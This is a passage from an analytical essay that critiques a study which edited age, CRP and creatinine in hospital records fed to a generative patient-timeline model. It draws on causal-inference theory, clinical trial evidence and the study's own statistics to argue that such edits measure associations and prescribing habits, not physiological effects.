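A drug entry in a patient's record represents an action, a doctor ordering the drug, whereas ages and test results describe the patient. An edited age or test result can answer a question about an intervention only if the researcher names an action that would produce the new value in a real person and the training data show what that action does. Akagi and colleagues edited age, CRP and creatinine. Nobody can change a patient's age, and CRP and creatinine change for many reasons that have very different consequences.

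### Many ways to reach one value

Epidemiologists debated the same problem with body weight before timeline models existed. Many observational studies compare the death rates of obese and lean people and report the difference as the effect of obesity. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, objected that these studies never specify what would make the obese people lean. A man can get from a body mass index (BMI) of 32 to one of 25 by eating less, exercising, having stomach surgery, taking up smoking or developing cancer. His risk of death at a BMI of 25 depends on how he lost the weight, so consistency fails. The vagueness also undermines exchangeability and positivity. People who exercise differ from people who have surgery, so a researcher who hasn't chosen an action can't say which differences to adjust for, or whether every patient could have taken it.

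In reply, *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (Pearl, 2018) defends the idea that obesity has consequences of its own. In Pearl's theory, a causal model is a set of equations for how each variable responds to the others. Setting BMI to 25 means replacing the equation for BMI and leaving the rest alone, and the result has a definite value even if nobody could do this to a person. This defence requires the equations, but a timeline model has only next-entry probabilities, which fit many different sets of equations. So even if Pearl's argument makes a what-if question meaningful, the simulated answer may be wrong.

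A more practical defence of loosely defined exposures is that they have served medicine well. Research on smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol began with crude comparisons and led to effective treatments. A loose definition does little harm if every route to a value has about the same effect, which researchers can sometimes check. Burgess and Cronjé (2024), in *Incorporating biological and clinical insights into variant choice for Mendelian randomisation*, give the example of LDL cholesterol, which genetic variants raise or lower through several mechanisms. Variants in many different gene regions that raise LDL are associated with more coronary heart disease, so the route seems to matter little for heart disease. It matters a lot for gallstones, since variants that lower LDL through the gene that statins target are associated with fewer gallstones, while variants that lower it through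 another region, perhaps by moving cholesterol into the bile, are associated with more.

The question "What does lower LDL do?" is therefore fairly clear for heart attacks but unclear for gallstones. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice*, a philosophy paper, describes a rule many researchers follow that also depends on the outcome. Under this rule, a variable is suitable for studying its effect on an outcome only if interventions on it are well defined with respect to that outcome.

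### Age

No treatment can turn a 65-year-old into an 80-year-old, so age is not a cause by the criterion in Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). Holland argued that "causes are only those things that could, in principle, be treatments in experiments", and he and the statistician Donald Rubin had the motto "no causation without manipulation". The experiment may be impractical or unethical, as long as it is conceivable. Holland held that race and gender fail this test because they are attributes, and a person whose attribute changed would no longer be the same person. The same reasoning applies to age. In Holland's example of a student who does well in an exam, saying she did well because her teacher coached her compares her result with the one she would have got without coaching, whereas saying she did well because she is a woman means only that women did better than men.

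Pearl's reply applies here too, since old age has consequences whether or not anyone can alter it. Another reply is to manipulate something else. Researchers can't change a job applicant's sex, but they can change the name on a CV and count the interview invitations. Similarly, they could show doctors charts that differ only in the patient's age and record what the doctors prescribe. Recorded age is a cause by Holland's standard, and this experiment would measure its effect on doctors, but not the effect of ageing on the lungs. One could also break age into parts, such as a weaker immune response or stiffer arteries, and imagine a drug that alters one of them. Adding fifteen years to the age entry doesn't specify which of these parts changes.

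People get older without any treatment, but they also accumulate medical events as they age, and changing only the age leaves those events out. Suppose a 65-year-old woman's record contains one blood pressure drug, a broken wrist and two clinic visits. If we add fifteen years to her age, the prompt describes an 80-year-old with the medical history of a younger person. Her record has none of the heart failure, falls and kidney trouble that are common by 80, so the model may forecast for her as it would for an exceptionally fit old woman. Or, if nearly empty records at 80 usually belong to patients who get most of their care at another hospital, the forecast may reflect those patients. In both cases, the forecast is not for the original woman fifteen years later.

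An example with invented numbers shows how much the edit can leave out. Suppose an infection kills 4% of otherwise healthy 65-year-olds and 8% of otherwise healthy 80-year-olds, and a chronic illness doubles the risk at either age. Suppose also that 30% of 65-year-olds and 70% of 80-year-olds have such an illness.

| Patients | Share with chronic illness | Average risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Real 65-year-olds | 30% | 5.2% |
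| The same patients, edited to age 80 | 30% | 10.4% |
| Real 80-year-olds | 70% | 13.6% |

The actual difference between the age groups is 8.4 percentage points. Changing only the patient's age gives 5.2, because it doesn't add the illnesses that would have developed over those years. The smaller figure is correct for 80-year-olds who have the illnesses of 65-year-olds, but that is an unusual group.

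A researcher who wanted the same patient fifteen years older could have the model simulate those fifteen years and then start the infection. Delphi-2M already simulates futures that long. The simulated patients would develop illnesses, and some would die before 80. The result would still differ from a comparison with today's 80-year-olds, who were born fifteen years earlier and grew up with different vaccines, diets and smoking habits. A model trained on about a decade of records can't easily separate the effect of being old from the effect of being born in the 1940s.

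### CRP as a marker

Doctors can change a patient's CRP in several ways. The liver makes CRP in response to signals from the immune system, mainly a protein called interleukin-6 (IL-6). People with high CRP have more heart disease. This might be because CRP damages the arteries, because something else, such as smoking, raises both CRP and the risk of heart disease, or because diseased arteries raise CRP.

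Mendelian randomisation, the genetic method behind the LDL findings, can help to separate these explanations. *The Association of C-Reactive Protein and CRP Genotype with Coronary Heart Disease* explains the reasoning. People inherit genetic variants at random, so those with a variant that raises CRP should resemble everyone else in smoking and social circumstances, and heart disease can't change their genes. If CRP caused heart disease, carriers would have more of it. *C-Reactive Protein and Coronary Heart Disease*, a review, describes studies with over 28,000 cases and 100,000 controls, none of which found more heart disease among carriers.

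Burgess and Cronjé point out that whether CRP appears to cause heart disease depends on which genetic variants are studied. Variants in the CRP gene show no link with heart disease, but variants in the IL-6 receptor gene, which also shift CRP, do. Among all the variants that predict CRP, some that raise it are linked to more heart disease and others to less. Burgess and Cronjé conclude that the IL-6 receptor is probably the cause and that CRP is only downstream of it.

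Drug trials also show that the effect of lowering CRP depends on how a drug lowers it. Canakinumab blocks interleukin-1β, which acts upstream of IL-6, and in the CANTOS trial it lowered CRP and reduced heart attacks. Ziltivekimab blocks IL-6 itself. Before its main trial, ZEUS, reported, the American College of Cardiology's *IL-6 as a Predictor of CV Risk Assessment* (2026) noted that a "biomarker effect does not guarantee event reduction". ZEUS enrolled 6,376 patients with diseased arteries, chronic kidney disease and raised CRP (Campbell, 2026, *ZEUS*). The drug's maker, Novo Nordisk (2026), announced that CRP had fallen as expected, but that the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths was 0.99 times the rate on placebo (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.11).

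ZEUS is also hard to reconcile with the genetic studies, which had implicated IL-6 signalling. Perhaps a lifelong difference in signalling prevents damage that a few years of treatment can't reverse. The trial's infection result is the most relevant to what-if simulation. More patients had serious infections on ziltivekimab than on placebo, although their CRP was lower. In ordinary hospital records, patients with a low CRP tend not to have a serious infection, so a model that learned this pattern and was given the patients' new CRP values would probably have forecast fewer infections.

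For patients in hospital with COVID-19, the closest evidence comes from tocilizumab, an arthritis drug that blocks the IL-6 receptor. It stops most CRP production, so CRP can fall even in patients whose lungs are getting worse. The British RECOVERY trial (2021) randomised about 4,100 patients with low oxygen and a CRP of at least 75 mg/L. Within 28 days, 31% of those assigned tocilizumab died, compared with 35% of those assigned usual care. In the smaller COVACTA trial, death rates were 19.7% with the drug and 19.4% with placebo. RECOVERY is good evidence that blocking IL-6 signals helps some very ill patients, but it doesn't show that lowering their CRP helped them.

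A patient's CRP can fall from 190 to 40 mg/L for different reasons, with different effects on her prospects. If an antibiotic has cured her bacterial pneumonia, her prospects are much better. If she was given tocilizumab, her chance of survival may have risen by a few percentage points. If a hypothetical drug only removed CRP from her blood, and CRP is just a marker, she gained nothing. A simulation that replaces 190 with 40 can't represent all three cases. Its forecast will mostly resemble the recovery from pneumonia, since most falls in CRP in ordinary records happen because patients are recovering.

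### When the edited value contradicts the record

An edited CRP can also contradict the entries around it. CRP doubles about every eight hours at its fastest, so a patient with a CRP of 10 mg/L at four in the morning can't reach 210 mg/L by ten. That rise would take about a day and a half. Akagi and colleagues added between 50 and 200 mg/L to a recorded value and changed nothing else. Their data include no vital signs, so the new value can only contradict other tests, diagnoses and drugs. In a record with vital signs, the same edit could put a CRP of 240 mg/L next to a normal temperature, white cell count and oxygen level.

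The model will continue such a record like any other. If the training data contain similar patients, such as people with a severe flare of arthritis and healthy lungs, the forecast will reflect them and the simulated death rate may hardly rise. That forecast would be reasonable for arthritis but wrong for worsening pneumonia. If the training data contain no similar patients, the model extrapolates, which is the positivity problem with a test result in place of a treatment.

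A researcher can use the model's probabilities as a rough check on whether an edited record is realistic. The chain rule lets them calculate how probable the edited value is given the earlier entries, and how probable the later entries are given the edited value. If the real value had a probability of 1 in 50 and the edited one has 1 in 50,000, the edit has probably created a patient unlike any in the training data. Editing several related entries together would help, but the researcher would then have to decide how high a fever and how low an oxygen level go with a CRP of 240, which requires a theory of how the illness affects these measurements.

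### Three causes of the same creatinine

Muscles produce creatinine at a fairly steady rate. The kidneys remove it mainly by filtering the blood, and they also secrete some directly into the urine. When production and removal balance:

creatinine in the blood = production / (filtration + secretion)

In the invented figures below, production is in milligrams per minute, and filtration and secretion are in millilitres of blood cleared per minute.

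| What has changed | Production | Filtration | Secretion | Creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 | 100 | 20 | 1.0 mg/dL |
| Kidneys lose a fifth of their filtration | 1.2 | 80 | 20 | 1.2 mg/dL |
| Patient has a fifth more muscle | 1.44 | 100 | 20 | 1.2 mg/dL |
| A drug blocks secretion | 1.2 | 100 | 0 | 1.2 mg/dL |

Several common drugs, including the antibiotic trimethoprim and the acid reducer cimetidine, can raise creatinine by blocking its secretion, without harming filtration. Extra muscle also raises creatinine and is, if anything, a sign of health. A patient taking one of these drugs, a patient with more muscle and a patient with damaged kidneys can all have the same creatinine value in the record, but only the one with damaged kidneys has a new medical problem.

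A timeline model's response to a higher creatinine is an average over its possible causes, weighted by how common each one is among similar patients. Suppose the risk of death is 8% at a normal creatinine, 16% if the kidneys are damaged, and still 8% if the cause is muscle or a drug. If kidney damage explains 70% of raised values at the training hospital, the simulated risk after the edit is 0.7 × 16% + 0.3 × 8% = 13.6%. The edit appears to add 5.6 percentage points, although kidney damage adds 8 and the other causes add nothing. In a model trained at a hospital where kidney damage explains only 40% of raised values, the same edit adds 3.2 points. Kidney damage has the same effect at both hospitals, and both models forecast correctly for their own patients.

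Loosely defined exposures are easier to defend when the change is large. Akagi and colleagues added 1, 3 or 5 mg/dL to creatinine. Neither extra muscle nor blocked secretion could plausibly raise creatinine from 1 to 6 mg/dL, so a rise of 5 must mean that the kidneys have almost stopped filtering. But it matters when they stopped, because someone on long-term dialysis may live with a creatinine of 6 for years, while someone who reaches it within days is critically ill. A record that shows 0.9 yesterday, 5.9 today and no dialysis fits neither patient, since creatinine takes days to climb that far even after the kidneys fail completely. Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by writing the cause into the record, for example with a trimethoprim order before a small rise or several days of rising values before a large one.

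### Effects that pass through the doctors

Doctors also check creatinine before prescribing many drugs, because those drugs are risky for patients with weak kidneys. Akagi and colleagues chose creatinine partly because guidelines at the time advised caution with the antiviral remdesivir in patients with poor kidney function.

Suppose that a high creatinine does not itself raise the risk of death. A drug lowers that risk from 15% to 10%, and doctors give it to 60% of patients with a normal creatinine but only 20% of those with a high one. With a normal creatinine, simulated mortality is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 15% = 12%. Changing the creatinine to a high value makes it 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 15% = 14%. Mortality rises by two percentage points only because the simulated doctors give the drug less often.

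Fixing treatment at the same level in both sets of rollouts separates this effect from any effect that acts through the body. In the lower rows of the table, the raised creatinine comes from kidney damage that adds four points to the risk, with or without the drug.

| Scenario | Patients given the drug | Simulated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Original creatinine | 60% | 12% |
| Raised, harmless, doctors respond | 20% | 14% |
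| Raised, harmless, drug use held at 60% | 60% | 12% |
| Raised by kidney damage, doctors respond | 20% | 18% |
| Raised by kidney damage, drug use held at 60% | 60% | 16% |

In the version with kidney damage, the total rise is six points, four from the damage and two from prescribing. The calculation covers only one drug and needs the assumptions of the g-formula for that drug. Dialysis, fluids and transfers to intensive care also depend on creatinine, so the researcher would have to hold those fixed too.

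A creatinine edit is much better defined when the question is what doctors do. Prescribers react to the recorded number, whatever caused it, and that number alone could change through a laboratory mix-up, or researchers could change it deliberately in invented charts. If the model has data on everything else the doctors saw, a drop in simulated remdesivir use after creatinine is raised may be a fair estimate of how much a higher reading discourages doctors from prescribing the drug. The same edit is a poor guide to how much kidney damage raises the risk of death.

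Treatment can also make mortality fall as a reading gets worse. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, studied intensive care patients at the Boston hospital that supplied ETHOS's records. After adjusting for other recorded risk factors, they found that mortality was highest at a creatinine of 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell sharply above that. Use of continuous dialysis jumped at 3 and again at 6 mg/dL. They infer that dialysis protects the patients with the worst readings, though they say proving this would take prospective studies. Patients on long-term dialysis, who are used to high values, may explain part of the fall. Under either explanation, an accurate model of these records could simulate fewer deaths when a patient's creatinine is changed from 4 to 7 mg/dL.

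Age edits may also work partly through treatment. Lengerich and colleagues found a jump in mortality at 80 in all three versions of the Boston data, which span decades, although biology doesn't change abruptly on a birthday. Jumps at 50, 55 and 60 had smoothed out over time. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015) found small jumps at 67 and 86 in older American pneumonia records. They suggest that retirement may have changed people's insurance and their readiness to seek care, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, but they warn that the jump at 86 could be an artefact. Adding fifteen years to the age of a 74-year-old patient would cross both 80 and 86.

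### Asthma and pneumonia

A well-known case of a treatment policy misleading a model dates from the mid-1990s. An American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana and colleagues recount that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a separate system, which learned readable rules, had produced one that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma.

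Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble early and get to hospital sooner. The pattern in the data was real, but sending asthmatic patients home because of it would have removed the care that produced it.

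The project's leaders chose logistic regression for use with patients, even though it had learned the same pattern, because they could see the weight on asthma and correct it. They could have repaired the neural networks too, but they were more worried about similar errors that nobody had noticed. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more flexible but still readable model to 14,199 patients from the project and found that asthma again appeared protective. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original team had missed. In records from 78 hospitals, Lengerich and colleagues found that the odds of death were 20% lower with asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain.

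A timeline model trained on these records would face the same problem if a researcher added asthma to a patient's history. But because the model simulates the transfer to intensive care as an entry, the researcher could block that entry in both sets of rollouts and see whether the apparent benefit of asthma disappeared. Some of the benefit might remain, because a patient who came to hospital a day early looks in the record like one with a mild illness, and changing the simulated future would not correct for that.

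### A comparison between kinds of patients

Holland's reading of the exam example applies to most of these edits. A claim that names an attribute as the cause describes an association across a population. The rise from 9% to 16% in the simulated risk of the woman with pneumonia is a difference between patients with her record and a CRP of 190 and patients with her record and a CRP of 40. The training data must contain reasonable numbers of both.

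Such comparisons can show whether the model has learned patterns that doctors already know, which patients a hospital should watch most closely, and how many deaths to expect in a trial that enrols only people with a high CRP. They can mislead if the kinds of patient compared are too unrealistic, such as an 80-year-old with the medical history of someone much younger.

The comparison applies directly to a single patient in one situation. Suppose the woman's CRP sample is still in the laboratory. Her doctor doesn't yet know which kind of patient she is, and her record has no later entries that the result could contradict. Running the model once for each possible result gives her forecast in each case. If the forecasts are nearly the same, the doctor has little reason to wait for the result before choosing a ward. If they are 9% and 16%, waiting an hour may be worthwhile.

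## Raising age, CRP and creatinine in COVID-19 patients

Akagi and colleagues took the records of patients admitted to the University of Tokyo Hospital with COVID-19 in 2023, raised their age, CRP or creatinine, and let the model continue each record. They then counted how many simulated patients died, received the antiviral remdesivir or stayed in hospital for more than a week. Most outcomes changed in the direction doctors would expect, and they conclude that timeline models can serve as counterfactual simulators for individual patients. Their results support a weaker claim, because a model that had learned only which patients tend to die would probably have produced much the same pattern.

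### The model, the patients and the edits

The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, with 12 layers and 146 million parameters. Akagi and colleagues trained it on the hospital's records of 340,659 patients from January 2011 to December 2022. Its vocabulary has 17,995 items, of which about 60% are diagnosis codes, 11% are the 2,000 bins for numeric test results, and 9% are drugs. The records include neither vital signs nor oxygen treatment. The lack of oxygen data is a serious gap for a lung infection, since doctors judge how ill a COVID-19 patient is largely by how much oxygen the patient needs.

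The study included 195 admissions of 191 people who tested positive for COVID-19 within 24 hours before or after admission. The age simulations used all 195 admissions, the CRP simulations used the 184 with a CRP result, and the creatinine simulations used the 183 with a creatinine result. Akagi and colleagues added 5, 10 or 15 years to the patient's age, 50, 100, 150 or 200 mg/L to CRP, or 1, 3 or 5 mg/dL to creatinine. They drew 256 seven-day rollouts from each edited record, starting at admission for the age edits and at the time of the blood test for the CRP and creatinine edits.

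The age edit is ambiguous because the model records the time of every entry as the patient's age, to the minute. A researcher could add fifteen years to every entry, so that a hip fracture at 60 becomes one at 75, or only to entries from the latest admission, which leaves a fifteen-year gap with no recorded medical care. These two prompts describe quite different patients, and Akagi and colleagues do not specify which they used.

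The CRP edits may also change the model's input less than their clinical size suggests, because the model receives each test result as a percentile. Suppose 150 mg/L is at the 97th percentile of the hospital's CRP results and 350 mg/L is at the 99.8th. Adding 200 mg/L then moves the input only from 0.970 to 0.998. In a forecasting study with a related model, *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (Akagi, Seki and colleagues, 2026), the group spread out the extreme percentiles because abnormal results crowd together at the ends of the scale.

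### Results against the expected directions

Akagi and colleagues had no true outcomes to compare the edited simulations against, so they wrote down the direction in which each edit should move each outcome and checked whether the simulated outcomes moved that way. For each difference they computed a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real one. By convention, values below 0.05 count as significant.

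| Edit | Outcome | Expected | Simulated | p-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Death | Rise | Rise, clearest at +15 years | 0.0055 at +15 |
| Age | Remdesivir use | Rise | No consistent trend | |
| Age | Stay over 7 days | Rise | No consistent trend | |
| CRP | Death | Rise | Rise | 0.3125 to 0.0031 |
| CRP | Remdesivir use | Rise | Rise | 0.1547 to 0.0095 |
| CRP | Stay over 7 days | Rise | Rise | 0.0270 at +150, 0.0070 at +200 |
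| Creatinine | Death | Rise | Rise | 0.0113 to below 0.0001 |
| Creatinine | Remdesivir use | Fall | Fall | 0.0589 to 0.0002 |
| Creatinine | Stay over 7 days | Rise | Rise, not significant | 0.2879 to 0.1649 |

Six of the nine expectations are each supported by at least one significant result. The results for a seventh, longer stays with higher creatinine, are in the expected direction but not significant.

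The check doesn't account for the size of the change. The model would pass whether adding 200 mg/L to CRP raised simulated deaths from 5% to 6% or from 5% to 50%. Akagi and colleagues show the event rates only as bars in a chart and give p-values in the text, so it is hard to judge whether the sizes of the changes are realistic.

### A model that knows only associations would pass

The expected directions come from clinical guidelines and observational studies. Older age is a risk factor for severe COVID-19. High CRP reflects inflammation and is linked to a worse course of illness, and patients with poor kidney function die more often. These are associations between a patient's condition and the outcome of the illness, but the expected fall in remdesivir use comes from advice to prescribers.

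A clerk could pass the test by sorting past COVID-19 patients by CRP and recording the share of each group who died. Asked for the risk at a CRP 200 mg/L higher, the clerk would read off a higher number. This would happen whether CRP causes deaths or is only higher in patients who are already very ill, so passing the test can't help anyone decide between those two possibilities.

The check still has some use, since it can catch a model that has learned nothing or has learned something doctors know to be wrong. It would have caught the pneumonia models that treated asthma as protective. But the Tokyo study doesn't test whether a model can separate association from effect. That requires a case where the two point in opposite directions, such as a drug that saves lives in trials but that doctors give mostly to their sickest patients.

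### The missing age effects

Akagi and colleagues give two reasons why age did not affect remdesivir use or length of stay. The patients' mean age was already above 65, so raising it further may have made little difference. Infection-control rules also required many COVID-19 patients to stay in hospital for a set time, even with mild disease, so age could have less effect on when they were discharged. They suggest that the model may have correctly learned how little age mattered in this setting.

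The second reason is plausible for length of stay. But on 8 May 2023 Japan moved COVID-19 into the same legal category as seasonal influenza and ended compulsory isolation. A model trained on records to the end of 2022 would still simulate lengths of stay typical of the old rules for patients admitted after that date.

The first reason explains the findings on remdesivir better than those on deaths. Doctors may have regarded nearly everyone over 65 as high-risk, in which case another ten years would not change their prescribing. But COVID-19 mortality keeps rising steeply through the seventies and eighties, so fifteen extra years should add many deaths in a group this old. Akagi and colleagues found only a modest increase. As the previous section explained, adding years without the illnesses that come with them gives an unusually healthy 80-year-old, and this could account for part of the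 shortfall.

The starting point of the rollouts may also have contributed. Patients could enter the study through a positive test up to 24 hours after admission, but the age simulations began at admission, so some prompts may have contained no sign of COVID-19. The model would then have simulated little remdesivir for those patients at any age.

Whatever explains the null results, Akagi and colleagues' interpretation of them weakens the test. They counted results in the expected direction as evidence for the model, but when a result didn't match, they suggested that the model might have been right and the expectation wrong. The discharge rules were public, so they could have predicted in advance that age would not affect length of stay, and the results could have contradicted that prediction.

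### Remdesivir and the kidneys

The fall in remdesivir use is among the strongest results in the study, and it fits the advice Japanese doctors had at the time. That advice depended on eGFR, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood, which laboratories calculate from creatinine, age and sex. By the standard Japanese formula, a 70-year-old man with a creatinine of 0.9 mg/dL has an eGFR of about 64. Raising his creatinine by 1 mg/dL lowers his eGFR to about 28, and raising it by 3 mg/dL lowers his eGFR to about 13.

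The Japanese label advised against remdesivir below an eGFR of 30 unless the doctor judged that the benefit outweighed the risk. Even the smallest creatinine edit would put this man below that threshold. According to the regulator's old wording, reproduced in PMDA's *レムデシビルの「使用上の注意」等の改訂について* (2024), a notice of changes to the drug's precautions, the reasons were that an additive in the infusion can build up in the kidneys, laboratory studies had found effects on kidney tissue, and nobody had run trials in patients with kidney disease.

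Guidance abroad changed during 2023, the year of the simulated admissions. Gilead (2023), which makes remdesivir, reported no new safety signals in 163 hospital patients with severe kidney problems. The European Commission extended the approval to such patients on 26 June, according to Renal Interventions' *Remdesivir supplemental drug application for CKD patients approved by FDA*. The American approval followed in July. The American label requires no dose adjustment or eGFR test, according to Healio's *FDA approves Veklury for COVID-19 treatment in patients with severe renal impairment* (2023). Japan's regulator did not drop its advice until 29 November 2024, so the training records and the 2023 admissions fall under the same Japanese label.

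Doctors sometimes prescribe a drug before its label supports the use. *Remdesivir administration for Japanese COVID-19 patients undergoing maintenance hemodialysis* describes a Japanese team that began treating dialysis patients with reduced doses in June 2021. *Treatment pattern and clinical outcomes of remdesivir in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* (Yoshida, Taguchi and colleagues, 2024) used Japanese insurance claims to study hospital patients with severe kidney disease who had received the drug. The model could therefore have learned from some exceptions to the rule. Prescribing in Tokyo could also have loosened in 2023 as news arrived from abroad, in which case a model trained on data up to 2022 would simulate too little remdesivir for patients with poor kidney function. The error would be larger for an American hospital, because the model would reproduce caution that the regulator had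 since withdrawn.

The simulated fall in remdesivir use therefore reflects prescribing practice. The effect of rising creatinine on remdesivir use probably changed when Japan's regulator deleted the warning, although kidney physiology stayed the same.

The hospital's records also list eGFR as a separate test result, the eleventh most common numeric test in the group's forecasting study. Akagi and colleagues edited one variable at a time, so if a patient's eGFR was already in the prompt, the edited record would show a creatinine of 1.9 beside an eGFR of 64, which is arithmetically impossible. The simulated prescribing would then depend on which number the model relied on. If eGFR came after the prompt, the model would generate it, probably with a value that fits the edited creatinine.

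### Real patients or simulated ones as the baseline

The baseline for an edited simulation can be either the patients' recorded outcomes or the outcomes simulated from their unedited records. Akagi and colleagues describe using the recorded outcomes. They calculate the real event rate by dividing the number of real events by the number of patients, then compare it with the average simulated probability after the edit.

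Their count of simulations suggests that they also ran the unedited records. They report 622,592 simulations in total. With 256 rollouts per record, that is 2,432 records:

195 × 4 + 184 × 5 + 183 × 4 = 2,432

The study has three age edits, four CRP edits and three creatinine edits. The multipliers 4, 5 and 4 are each one higher, so the total matches exactly if Akagi and colleagues also simulated every patient unedited. With the edited records alone, the total would be 478,720. The reference in their statistical tests is "the actual condition", which could mean either the recorded outcomes or the unedited simulations.

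Akagi and colleagues also report 4,864 simulated trajectories for the age experiment, but 195 admissions with 256 rollouts each give 49,920 for a single age edit. The reported figure equals 19 × 256, so someone may have dropped the last digit of 195. The error is probably only in the text, since the grand total requires all 195 admissions.

As the first section noted, a comparison with recorded outcomes makes forecasting error look like an effect of the edit:

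edited simulation − real rate = (edited simulation − unedited simulation) + (unedited simulation − real rate)

The second bracket is the forecasting error. Suppose 5% of the real patients died, and the model simulates 7% deaths from their unedited records and 9% when their CRP is raised. The edited simulation is four percentage points above the real death rate, but the edit caused only two of them. If the model had simulated 3% deaths from the unedited records and 5% from the edited ones, the edited simulation would match the real death rate, even though the edit still added two points.

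There is some reason to expect a forecasting error here. Vaccination, earlier infection and milder variants had made COVID-19 much less deadly by 2023 than it was in 2020 and 2021. The model measures time from each patient's birth and does not receive the calendar date, so it may carry over some of the higher death rate from the earlier years. Patient selection could add to the error. Researchers picked people who turned out to have COVID-19, including some who tested positive after the age at which the simulations began. Those people would have received more remdesivir in reality than in the simulations.

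Using an unedited simulation as the baseline avoids most of this error. The data generator for *ICare-DT* (2026), a model that forecasts the course of intensive care patients, does this. It picks an hour in a patient's stay and starts two simulations from the same state, one with a treatment switched on and one with it off. The Tokyo group appears to have run the simulations needed for an equivalent comparison. A table of the real, unedited simulated and edited simulated event rates for each outcome would show how much of each difference came from the edit.

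### What the p-values measure

Akagi and colleagues used Welch's t-test, which compares the averages of two independent groups, but here both groups contain the same patients. A frail patient has a high risk with or without the edit, so the test treats the large differences between patients as noise, although they affect both groups equally.

In an invented example with 184 patients, the average simulated risk of death is 6% before a CRP edit and 8% after it. The standard deviation of individual risks is 12 percentage points before the edit and 14 after it, but the standard deviation of the change in each patient's risk is only 4 points. Eleven of the patients actually died, which matches the 6% average before the edit.

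| Comparison of the same two-point rise | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Edited simulations and real outcomes, independent test | 2.0 points | 0.32 |
| Edited and unedited simulations, independent test | 1.4 points | 0.14 |
| Edited and unedited simulations, paired test | 0.3 points | Below 0.0001 |

If the baseline is simulated, the paired test is the right one, and it might show that some of the study's non-significant results, such as the p-value of 0.3125 for deaths, are clear shifts in the model's forecasts. Pairing would help less if the baseline is the real outcomes, because each patient either died or survived, and a death rate based on a few deaths among fewer than 200 patients is noisy.

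The number of tests introduces an error in the other direction. Ten edits and three outcomes make 30 comparisons, and Akagi and colleagues describe no correction for multiple comparisons. Even if none of the edits had any effect, one or two p-values would be expected to fall below 0.05. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by 30, which gives a threshold of 0.0017. At that threshold, the strongest creatinine results for deaths and remdesivir use remain significant, but none of the reported CRP and age results do. This correction is strict, since the outcomes are related and the larger edits repeat the smaller ones.

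Even a perfect test would show only that the edit changes the model's output for patients like these. Applying the same test to the clerk's table of past deaths would also give a tiny p-value.

### Good forecasts and untested edits

The same group has strong evidence that its models forecast well. Akagi and colleagues tested them on 7,907 patients admitted in 2023, none of whose records were used in training. They took each patient's record at noon on every hospital day up to day 30, which gave 103,579 prompts. From each prompt they simulated 256 seven-day futures and compared these with what happened.

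They checked eight events: death, discharge, two kinds of transfusion, orders for antibiotics against the resistant bacterium MRSA, and three abnormal blood results. For each, they divided the number of real events by the number the model had predicted. The ratios were close to 1.0 for all eight events over every period from one to seven days, though the model tended to predict slightly too many abnormal results. The simulated test values also matched the real ones better than values drawn at random from the hospital's 2022 records did.

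These results support the accuracy of simulations from unedited records in a what-if comparison, but only indirectly for the COVID-19 study, which used a different model. The group trained the forecasting model further on records from 2022 alone, to bring it up to date with recent practice, but describes no such step for the COVID-19 model. Accuracy across all admissions, fewer than 1% of which ended in death, also doesn't guarantee accuracy for the 195 COVID-19 patients.

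The edited half has no such support, since an edited record has no real future to compare with. Two models can make the same forecasts for every real patient but different forecasts for an edited one. Suppose that CRP and LDH, a blood marker of tissue damage, are always both high or both low in the training records, and that the risk of death is 12% when they are high and 4% when they are low. If one model relies entirely on CRP and another entirely on LDH, no forecasting test on real patients can distinguish them. But if a researcher raises CRP alone in a patient with low values of both, the first model's forecast jumps to 12% and the second's stays at 4%. Real tests never move together this strictly, but they often move closely enough that forecasting scores are weak evidence of how a model responds when only one of them changes.

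The COVID-19 study also selected patients less strictly. It included people whose earlier records were in the training data, because there were too few events without them. Akagi and colleagues argue that editing the prompts made the simulated histories different from those in the training data. This is a weak defence, since each edit leaves most of a long record unchanged and the unedited simulations use the original records. The overlap is probably a small problem, though. The training data contained no records from 2023, so the model could not have memorised the outcomes. It also predicted the next entry nearly as well for new patients as for those in the training data, with a typical probability for the correct entry of 7.1% and 7.7% respectively.

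### The claim about physiology

Akagi and colleagues write that their results suggest this kind of training is "capable of capturing underlying physiological relationships and treatment behaviors". The remdesivir result is good evidence that the model captures treatment behaviors. The claim about physiology needs evidence that the model responds to a change in the body as a real body would, and results in the expected directions can't provide it. In the same discussion, they also make the more modest claim that the model can "reproduce real-world associations", which their results support.

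The group's forecasting study gives a better example of physiological knowledge. In a simulated blood test of a newborn, the average volume of a red blood cell was 122.0, and the value calculated from the other simulated results was 121.9. The model was never given the formula, but a model can learn this relationship from association alone because it is true by definition in every blood sample, whatever doctors do. By contrast, the relationship between CRP and death depends on why CRP is high, and an edit raises CRP without any underlying cause.

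The group did not simulate alternative treatments. They judged that this would need proper causal modelling, and they add that researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate such simulations. In the forecasting study, they write that virtual trials may need to use their method "in conjunction with rigorous causal inference techniques". The concerns about causality and evaluation apply at least as strongly to the edits they did make, because raising a patient's age, CRP or creatinine does not correspond to any one action, as a prescription does.

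Akagi and colleagues suggest that showing patients the higher simulated mortality at older ages could encourage them to start treatment sooner. But the age simulations compare people at least five years apart, all of them admitted to hospital and treated in the usual way. None of the simulated patients delayed treatment, so the difference in mortality doesn't measure the effect of a delay.

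## Comparing simulated futures with similar real patients

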